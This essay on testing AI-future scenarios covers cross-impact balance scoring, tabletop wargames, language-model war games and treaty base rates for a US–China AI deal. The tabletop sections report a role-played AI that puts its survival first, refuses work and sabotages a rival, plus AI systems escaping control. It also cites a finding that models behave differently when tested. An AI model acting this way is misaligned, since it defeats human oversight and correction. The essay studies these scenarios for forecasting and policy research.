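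This condition can rule out almost all combinations. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) works through an example of five people who influence one another's opinions. Each person may agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations of opinion, and only two of them are consistent. The condition resembles the equilibrium question, with factors in place of actors, and Weimer-Jehle's textbook draws an analogy with game theory. But a factor such as the state of a technology has no interests, so the scores have to cover every kind of influence.

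### A worked example

This example uses three factors in a possible AI deal between the United States and China. Trust between the two countries is low or high, and verification technology is immature or mature. The two governments have no deal, a pledge without inspections, or a pause with inspections. The states of these factors can combine in 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways. Each row of the table scores the effects of one state on the states of the other two factors. The scores are invented.

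| | Low trust | High trust | Immature verification | Mature verification | No deal | Pledge | Inspected pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | | | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| High trust | | | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Immature verification | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| Mature verification | −1 | +1 | | | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| No deal | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | | |
| Pledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
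| Inspected pause | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | | | |

Immature verification, for example, scores −3 for its effect on an inspected pause, because inspectors would have few reliable ways to check compliance. The scores for a state's effects on the alternative states of any one factor add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because whatever promotes one state of a factor also holds back its alternatives.

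*AI 2040* had encountered the combination of an inspected pause and immature verification. This combination fails even with high trust. The inspected pause scores −2 (+1 from high trust and −3 from immature verification), while a pledge scores 3 (+1 and +2), so on these scores the governments would settle for a pledge. The next table gives the totals for this combination and three others, with the total of the best alternative state in brackets.

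| Combination | Trust | Verification | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust, immature verification, inspected pause | 1 (−1) | −3 (3) | −2 (3) | Fails |
| Low trust, immature verification, no deal | 2 (−2) | 2 (−2) | 3 (2) | Consistent |
| High trust, mature verification, inspected pause | 3 (−3) | 3 (−3) | 3 (0) | Consistent |
| Low trust, mature verification, no deal | 0 (0) | −2 (2) | 1 (0) | Fails |

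The other eight combinations also fail, which leaves a race between rivals who distrust each other and a treaty between governments that trust each other and can verify compliance. The combination of high trust, mature verification and no deal is one of the less obvious failures. Any two of its states could coexist, so it might well pass a check of pairs like the one GO-Science used in 2023. It fails here because trust and verification together strongly favour an inspected pause.

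Weimer-Jehle also describes how to repair a failed combination: move every failing factor to its best-supported state, and repeat until nothing changes. If we start from high trust, immature verification and an inspected pause, the first round changes verification to mature and the pause to a pledge. The inspected pause then has the highest total again, so the pledge changes back to an inspected pause and the process ends at the treaty. The project made essentially the same repair to its story.

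But the project put its verification programme before the deal, when trust would presumably still be low. This is the last combination in the table, and it fails because low trust and the absence of a deal both count against mature verification. By these scores, a programme begun during the race would decline unless something outside the table kept it going, such as an accident that frightened one government into funding it.

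An expert might reply that the score is wrong, because governments that distrust each other have more reason to want verification. Swapping the two scores, so that low trust gives −1 to immature verification and +1 to mature verification, makes the two states tie at zero. Low trust and mature verification are then consistent, so the technology can be ready before governments trust each other. In this example, whether the opening of Plan A fits together depends on one judgement about distrust, and the arithmetic can't show which judgement is right.

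### What the method found in published climate scenarios

The IPCC built its emissions scenarios of 2000 around four main storylines without using a formal method of this kind, which made them a natural test. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied cross-impact balance analysis to them and found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set contained too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The method could reveal this gap because it covers every combination, including those nobody had thought to write up.

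The *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail about Schweizer's doctoral research, on which the article is based. Some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional states. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed those of any IPCC scenario, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. The lowest-emission scenarios became much more consistent when Schweizer increased the influence of global environmental policy.

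Schweizer concludes that the scenarios were not equally plausible as accounts of long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them that way. This is a reasonable conclusion about where the world might settle, but a weaker objection to a story about change, since a country replacing its coal plants is in a transitional state for decades. *AI 2040* is also mostly about transition, so its middle chapters could fail the test without being unrealistic, but it would need to explain what keeps the situation from slipping back. Kemp-Benedict (2012), commenting on the climate study in *Telling better stories*, judged that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

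### Why a consistent story may still be improbable

None of these totals is a probability. In the worked example, the totals of the chosen states add up to 9 for the treaty and 7 for the race. This shows that the parts of the treaty world support one another more strongly, but not how likely that world is. Counting starting points doesn't give probabilities either. If a factor keeps its current state when its states tie, the repair procedure leads from six of the twelve combinations to the treaty and from the other six to the race. That doesn't give each outcome a 50 percent chance, because the twelve starting points aren't necessarily equally likely.

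The climate case also shows that a consistent scenario may be unlikely. Very carbon-intensive futures were consistent, and Schweizer noted that emissions at the time were following the highest rates the IPCC had considered. Yet by 2020 researchers were disputing whether RCP8.5, another pathway with very high emissions, was likely. Coal, growth and weak policy may support one another even if cheap solar power makes the combination improbable.

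Discarding inconsistent combinations can also lead an analyst to underestimate risk, because it in effect gives them a probability of zero. Bunn (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem when a risk estimate may be too high but must not be too low. In the worked example, every combination of low trust and an inspected pause fails the consistency check, but a risk analyst should worry about a treaty between governments that distrust each other and are looking for a way out.

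The scores are opinions. Analysts can take them from published research, experts or estimates based on experience, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. Weimer-Jehle warns that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. Small differences of opinion can change which scenarios are consistent. If low trust gave +1 each to no deal and a pledge, instead of +2 and 0, the race would no longer be consistent, but a pledge that nobody can check would be.

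One way to handle uncertain scores is to vary them at random and see which combinations stay consistent. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) did this for Germany's energy transition, using 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. Each score had a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and scores with lower ratings varied more. The paper measured a scenario's robustness by the share of runs in which it stayed consistent. This method deals with uncertainty about individual scores, but not with an error they all share.

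Experts who score as a group could well make such a mistake. Ross and Ross note that a majority or a dominant individual can determine the result, and that panels rarely record dissent. To address this, they had one AI model play five experts who were told to argue, and kept the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. Anyone can inspect the reasoning, which is an improvement on most workshops. But five characters played by one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different training.

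Adding up separate effects also misses cases in which one factor changes the effect of another. The example assumes that mature verification builds trust. It would if both governments were keeping the agreement, but if one were cheating, better inspections would expose it and destroy any existing trust. Weimer-Jehle handles such cases with a separate table for each situation. An analyst could fill in one table for when both governments are honest and another for when one has a hidden data centre.

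## Testing a scenario by having people play it out

An analyst who scores how Beijing would react to a treaty, or an author who writes that reaction into a story, is guessing what other people would do. In a tabletop exercise, players make these decisions instead, each trying to get what their own character wants.

### How an AI exercise works

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It starts at April 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen the files it needs to run its own copy. The project considers this the last point where its scenario is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves, and the players decide what those are. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance offers a newer version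 in its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, which starts in January 2028.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing the AI in one game. About a dozen people sat around a table, in roles that included a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the game. Adler first rolled dice to find out what his character valued, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

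Players can make choices that a story's author would not have thought of. In one game, the Trump administration took over the leading American company. The person playing the AI then refused to work on more capable systems until people the AI trusted were in power, though the AI was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The AI Futures Project says its exercise produces stories that are roughly in equilibrium, because each participant follows the incentives of a role. This is an advantage over having one author write both sides of a negotiation, although the designers still choose the roles.

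Other exercises give players more or less freedom. Intelligence Rising began as free role play and dates back to 2018, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Each turn covered two years, and an expert facilitator decided the outcome of every action, public or secret. The designers later wrote rules for the actors' powers, the research they could do and random events, so that less depended on the facilitator. Typically four teams play governments and AI companies for four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

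The American research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises for 10 to 16 people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the participants play senior US officials advising the president and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. RAND writes both turns in advance, so nothing the players decide in the first can prevent the crisis in the second. These exercises record how Americans might reason in a crisis, but nobody plays China, so they lack the opponents who make role play a test of a story.

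### Whether role play predicts decisions

The best evidence that role play can predict real decisions comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. Green (2002) compared three ways of forecasting decisions in five real conflicts, and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more, for a total of eight. Green disguised each conflict and listed the decisions that might have ended it. Some students acted out the parties' dealings with one another, which he calls simulated interaction. Other students read the description and used their own judgement, as did 23 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

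| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union and the government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker selling through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers' investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
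| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average correct | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role players did best in all eight conflicts, which was not what people expected. Green and a colleague had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each group would be, and the median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role players. Repeating the role play helped further. The outcome that role players reached most often was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three.

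*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that the design of the first study favoured the game theorists, so role play's real advantage is probably larger than the study found. But Armstrong has worked with Green on this research, and eight conflicts is a small sample. Green also compiled six of the eight lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, when he knew what had happened. And there is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the study compares role play with their judgement more than with game theory itself.

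The dispute over the Euphrates is the closest to an AI negotiation. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called them together. An AI deal could also involve two rival governments, something both badly want, and a threat by one to destroy the other's facilities. But both sides in 1975 knew what a dam did, whereas the parties to an AI deal might disagree about whether the danger exists. A student can also imagine being an Iraqi minister much more easily than being a superintelligence. Adler says the plans he made while playing the AI were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

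Green's role players also had to predict only one decision, but a scenario contains many. If players had a 62 percent chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, they would get all five right about 9 percent of the time. His results therefore give some support to using role play to predict a single decision, such as whether China would accept a particular offer, but much less to treating a finished game as a forecast of the next decade.

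### What happened in the AI exercises

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. Most games ended with superintelligence, which obeyed its makers in some games and was misaligned in others. Every game had cyberattacks, some had invasions of Taiwan, and a few had a full world war. Readers can learn little from how often superintelligence appeared, because AI ability in the game rises at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. The invasions and wars are more interesting, since players had to choose them.

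By 2024, facilitators of Intelligence Rising had run 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours of play. In the games, races between teams tended to make the world less stable. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but didn't stop it, and governments were usually still dealing with the effects of one generation of AI when the next arrived. The games predate today's AI agents, so they are better evidence about rivalry than about the technology.

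In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players don't know who is responsible. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials. The players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if the culprit was an AI system that had escaped control, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to stop it spreading. *AI 2040* expects a shared fear of losing control to bring the US and Chinese governments together, but in these games that fear helped only if the US government could tell an AI escaping control from a Chinese attack.

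The players' existing beliefs mattered as much in the Two Moonshots exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, summarises six runs of it. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company then says it has already built it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. RAND has since run ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

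Girven, in the RAND centre's newsletter, describes the series as a growing empirical base on how people reason about AI policy. That seems fair, but even if an American official is willing to seek a deal, the other side must be willing too.

### How often players agreed to slow down

Nobody has published how often these games lead to a pause or an international agreement. The AI Futures Project lists outcomes that recur in its games but doesn't say how many games included a pause. RAND's players can recommend an agreement, but nobody plays the other side, so it can't be signed. In Intelligence Rising, players repeatedly turned to international agreements but found them hard to keep. In one AI race game, an agreement helped to calm a conflict near Taiwan because its terms required peace. Alphabet's player then broke it by pursuing artificial general intelligence, and the rest of the world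 united against the United States, which had sponsored the agreement.

Counting how often players reach an outcome would be useful, even though the count would be imprecise. Suppose players failed to agree on a pause in all of ten games. If the true rate of agreement were 26 percent, that would still happen about one time in twenty. With thirty failures in thirty games, the equivalent rate would be about 10 percent. But these rates apply to a particular game and the kind of people who play it, and different starting conditions can change them completely.

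One participant played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American president was more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect in reality. The president led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the competent and worried government was China's. It had little to offer a United States that was ahead and unconcerned, even Brazil was afraid to support its proposal, and the AIs won easily. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly, and two games can't settle how much influence China has. But they suggest that much of Plan A's success in an exercise comes from the designers' assumptions about the president.

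### The designers' influence on the result

A facilitator or the rules determine whether a cyberattack works, how persuasive an AI is and how fast research goes. Experts often disagree on these questions, and players can't discover the answers by playing. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model. In the second turn, the designers introduce a freely downloadable rival that is just as capable and has few safeguards, and governments lose the leverage they had over the first developer. This is a useful problem to give officials, but it doesn't show that regulation fails, because the designers wrote that loss of leverage into the scenario.

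The same people may also write the story and design its test. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, then based the starting point and pace of their own exercise on the finished story. The AI Futures Project says that tabletop exercises informed *AI 2040* as well. A reader who treats the games as independent support for the scenarios would count some of the same assumptions twice. A sceptic who expects slow progress could provide a better test by writing the starting conditions and running the game, with the same players if possible.

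The results also depend on who takes part. Past players of the AI Futures Project's exercise include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. RAND chose a mix of technical and non-technical people, but it looked for officials whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it. Beliefs about safety strongly affected the advice in Two Moonshots, so players who already worry about AI will probably seek a deal more readily than a real cabinet would. The person playing China is also unlikely to have worked in the Chinese government.

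Players know they are in a game. Green's students knew that too and still predicted real decisions fairly well, so this alone doesn't make the method useless. It is probably a more serious problem when the stakes are extreme. A player who starts a world war in a four-hour game faces none of the consequences, and may have started it because the session was nearly over.

### Language models as players

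Human exercises need a dozen busy people for an afternoon, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their options ran from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, though some models did reduce the violence.

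Earlier studies also found that models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over a game. Payne cites a comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Replacing people with models could therefore make stories about an AI race end in war too often.

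It could also have the opposite effect, depending on the model and the game. In an earlier tournament that Payne helped run, models made nearly 32,000 choices about whether to cooperate. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this ruined them, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. In the nuclear games, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one, and Payne describes it as turning from apparent passivity to calculated aggression. Deadlines are common in stories about AI races. Behavior also varied between models in a game about Greenland's sovereignty, where *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found escalation rates from 8.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 percent for Kimi K2.6.

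In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much simplified AI race. Each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps and always pays more that round. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end wins a large prize but may then lose everything. The chance of losing everything is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that chose unsafe development in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

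In an earlier experiment with human players, unsafe choices were linked to the opponent's last move, who was ahead, and the player's own first choice. The seven models that Pham and colleagues tested had no common strategy, and models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to their rivals. Some could reproduce the rules well but made mistakes about the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to label their answers, could change their next move. It is hard to interpret a model's move in such a game as a decision about safety without checking that the model can correctly identify who is ahead.

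Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which is the subject of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). Most of these games are about military crises, where a treaty is hardly an option, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is closer to the question of an AI deal because it includes arms control.

Another project, *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, has models play Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek as they compete for computing power, money and influence in yearly steps. It compares the results with patterns from Intelligence Rising, such as the world's division into national blocs. A match would be weak confirmation, because the models' training data may include accounts of the human games.

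## Testing a scenario against base rates

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. No scenario writer or game designer controlled those cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often told a story about ignoring a base rate. In the 1970s he was writing a school textbook with a team in Israel, whose members expected to finish in about two years. When he asked a colleague on the team how similar groups had done, the colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had already known these figures when he made his own forecast, but he had based it on the chapters still to write, much as a reader of *AI 2040* thinks about the next move in the plot.

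To test a scenario in this way:

1. Pick the steps on which the ending depends. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China have to sign a deal, the deal has to last, and it has to do what its authors intend.
2. For each step, write down what would count as the event and which past cases are comparable, before looking up how those cases turned out.
3. Count the outcomes, including the cases in which nothing happened.
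4. Adjust for the ways in which the new case differs, and state the size of each adjustment and the reason for it.

The order matters because anyone who already knows the results can choose a reference class that gives the answer they want. An optimist about treaties can cite decades of nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, while a pessimist can cite the deal with Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, complains that it is "only too easy to spin out yarns" about agreements that would solve political problems. Counting cases partly solves this problem, although the available counts are rougher than they look.

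### How often rivals agree to limits and inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why rivals seldom limit their weapons even though both would save money. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own side in a war. Let *τ* be the probability that monitoring detects cheating. If *τ* is too low, the inspected country will be tempted to cheat. If the inspections needed to raise *τ* reveal too much, the inspecting country may gain more by using what it has learnt than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the lowest *τ* that deters cheating is no higher than the highest *τ* that is safe for the inspected country. To use invented numbers, a minimum of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.8 would allow a deal. If the weapon is easy to hide in civilian factories, the minimum might rise to 0.9, which would rule out a deal.

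Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the inspections of Iraq after 1991, in talks between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They calculate from a standard dataset on national military power that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the problem important, but the figure isn't a base rate for failure, because they chose settings that differed from one another and did not count how often rivals reached a deal.

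Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 agreements since 1713, or roughly seven every ten years, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her definition is broad and includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Even a perfect list of agreements wouldn't give a base rate, because that also requires counting the years in which rivals could have signed one and didn't.

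Many agreements between states provide no independent check on compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the next two, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements fall into the lowest level, which has no oversight. Of the agreements with independent checks, 17 date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s.

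Wan's team did this work during a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. Some of the coding looks doubtful. The team lists the US–Soviet SALT talks among the achievements of independent inspection, but Coe and Vaynman explain that SALT I succeeded because each side could watch the other by satellite without inspectors. The zero for the 2000s is also odd, because a 2006 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Central Asia requires its members to accept international inspections. The decline since the 1990s is probably real, but a recount might change the exact numbers.

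### How long agreements last

Even a treaty's lifespan can be hard to state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in February 2011 for ten years. The Biden administration and Russia extended it unconditionally for five more, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, note that there are no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

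The treaty was legally in force for 15 years, but Russia suspended its participation after 12. Both sides had already stopped inspections in March 2020, after nine years, because of Covid-19, and never resumed them. The National Institute for Public Policy adds that the United States tends to keep to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped complying, so the legal lifespan can overstate how long a limit worked.

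The AI Futures Project estimates a 48 percent chance that Plan A's deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. The main nuclear deals between the United States and its adversaries that included inspections provide a rough check on this estimate.

| Agreement | In operation | How it ended | Lasted ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (Soviet Union, then Russia) | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating | Yes |
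| START I (Russia) | 1994–2009 | Expired on schedule | Yes |
| New START (Russia) | 2011–2026 | Expired without a successor | Yes, but inspections stopped after nine |
| Agreed Framework (North Korea) | 1994–2002 | Collapsed in a dispute over uranium enrichment | No |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The US withdrew | No |

Two of the five deals in the table collapsed within ten years, but none of the three with Moscow did. If the end of inspections counts as serious impairment, the totals rise to three of the five, including one of the three with Moscow. The base rate is therefore anywhere from 0 to 60 percent, depending on which countries are included and what counts as failure. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which narrows the range to between 20 and 57 percent. The project's 48 percent is towards the pessimistic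 end of that range. Adding narrower technical agreements, some of which ran their course, would lower the failure rate.

An AI deal might also become ineffective sooner than a nuclear one, because it faces two problems that have no close counterpart in missile treaties. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander uses START and the Iran deal as precedents and concludes that the plan should finish its work within a decade or two, partly because chips and algorithms improve every year. Eventually, a dangerous system can be trained on a few scattered computers that inspectors can't find. He also reports the project's estimate that a country which had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

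### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty can last for decades without changing much. Steven Hoffman's team spent ten years collecting studies of what treaties achieve. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, he writes that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. In 2022 they published a meta-analysis of the 82 better-quality ones, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties work better.

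The study measured average effects, not the share of treaties that succeed, so it doesn't show that an AI treaty would probably fail. Its method also suits treaties with many members, where researchers can compare countries that joined with countries that didn't. They can't make that comparison for a deal between two superpowers. The finding about enforcement is more useful because it gives a reason to raise or lower an estimate.

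Plan A does include enforcement, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side keeps its data centres where the other could destroy them, with some Chinese ones in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first, or that a false alarm could lead it to destroy them. Trade treaties rely on milder penalties, such as retaliatory tariffs, which governments can use repeatedly without starting a war. The record of trade treaties is therefore weak evidence that Plan A's enforcement would work.

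### A worked example: an inspected US–China limit on AI

Suppose the question is whether the United States and China will agree within ten years to limit AI development and allow inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one version, in which a coalition led by the two countries caps the computation used to train an AI system and verifies the cap by tracking chips. The United States and China have never signed an agreement with each other that limits their most important weapons and allows inspections, so the comparable event is the first such agreement between two rivals.

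One reference class is the Cold War superpowers. Both had tested nuclear weapons by 1949, and they signed their first treaty with on-site inspections of their own nuclear weapons, the INF Treaty, in 1987. That is one event in 39 years, or about 2.6 percent a year. The chance of at least one such event in ten years is

1 − (1 − 1/39)¹⁰ = 23 percent.

Another reference class covers six pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, each counted from the year the second rival first tested a weapon. It leaves out Britain and France, whose rivalry with Moscow ran largely through NATO.

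| Rivals | Years counted | Number of years | Inspected nuclear limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | 1949–1987 | 39 | Yes, in 1987 |
| United States and China | 1964–2025 | 62 | No |
| Soviet Union and China | 1964–1991 | 28 | No |
| India and China | 1974–2025 | 52 | No |
| India and Pakistan | 1998–2025 | 28 | No |
| United States and North Korea | 2006–2025 | 20 | No |

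This gives one event in 229 years, or a ten-year chance of 4 percent. Both estimates are based on the same treaty, and they differ by a factor of five only because they count different numbers of years without a treaty.

A single event is also weak evidence of how often such events happen. If the yearly chance had been constant, a wait of 39 years would be unsurprising for any ten-year probability from about 1 percent to about 60 percent. A broader definition that included inspections accepted as part of a larger group would change the answer again, because the United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries.

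#### Adjusting the estimates

Coe and Vaynman list three things that make agreement easier: a neutral inspector both sides trust, technology that lets each side watch the other from outside, and open societies. Large data centres are visible from space, which helps. But they may hold company secrets and be used for military work, and China is a closed society.

Distrust is harder to deal with, because the experts disagree about its effect. Wan and colleagues think that inspected agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Vaynman argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes rivals unsure of each other. A government that is certain its rival will cheat will not sign, but it may take the risk once it begins to doubt this, provided it can inspect. On her account, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an agreement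 more likely even if trust remained low.

Fear might raise them too. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to major international agreements if governments prepare treaty texts in advance. Some of that alarm already exists. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting. The nuclear record suggests that a scare brings modest agreements first. Within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, neither of which involved inspections. It took them another 24 years to agree to inspections of their own nuclear weapons. This fits Friedman's view that a credible path would start with narrow obligations and limited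 inspections instead of a grand bargain.

Someone might decide, for instance, that secrecy halves the odds of a deal and that fear of AI triples them. Together, these adjustments raise the odds by half, which turns 23 percent into 31 percent and 4 percent into 6 percent. But the 4 percent estimate, based on six rivalries, already includes 62 years in which China and the United States agreed to no such inspections, so lowering it for Chinese secrecy partly counts that secrecy twice. With only the adjustment for fear, it rises to 12 percent. The remaining gap, 12 to 31 percent, is about as narrow as these data allow, and it depends on two guessed multipliers.

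#### Comparison with the authors' estimates

*AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of adoption. Timewell reports that it rates Plan D, the outright race, as the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent. These figures look compatible with the base rates only if the date is ignored. In the story, the two countries sign in 2029, only just in time. For the three years from 2027 to 2029, the superpower record gives a probability of 7.5 percent and the six rivalries give 1.3 percent.

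The most hopeful author's estimate of 15 percent requires odds about twice as good as the superpower record implies, or about 13 times as good as the six rivalries imply. Doubling the odds seems defensible if leaders are as frightened as the plan supposes, but multiplying them by 13 requires believing that fear of AI will achieve what fear of nuclear war did not for decades. Plan A is also much more specific than "an inspected limit", since it covers nearly all the world's AI chips and makes research public, so it should be less likely.

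Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) were more optimistic. In July 2025 they gave such a treaty a 19 percent chance by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 40 percent by 2040. But the question covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, with or without inspectors, and the forecast is well over a year old.

### Does any reference class apply to AI?

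The political scientist Seva Gunitsky would reject some of this arithmetic. In September 2026, after a week in which prominent people in AI had put the chance of disaster at anywhere from 10 to 25 percent, his *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) raised much the same objection that the climate researchers Grübler and Nakicenovic had made to probabilities for emissions. He argues that nobody can work out the probability of an existential threat, because there are "no cases to build it from". People may still state a percentage, but it measures only their confidence.

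A common reply is that people have called AI unprecedented many times before, and that their predictions form a reference class. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. TheZvi quotes Joshua Saxe, a sceptic of Plan A, who wonders why people did not learn from this.

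In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo points to a different record, that of people who have repeatedly predicted that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would hit a wall. He says they have done terribly. Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

Both records are real, but each side has collected the other's failures. A fair test would take every dated prediction about AI from a fixed period, by enthusiasts and sceptics alike, and score them all by the same rule. Even a poor record would not settle the matter, because if only one in twenty claims that a technology threatens humanity were true, each new claim would still deserve a great deal of attention. The record also can't include a warning of extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it.

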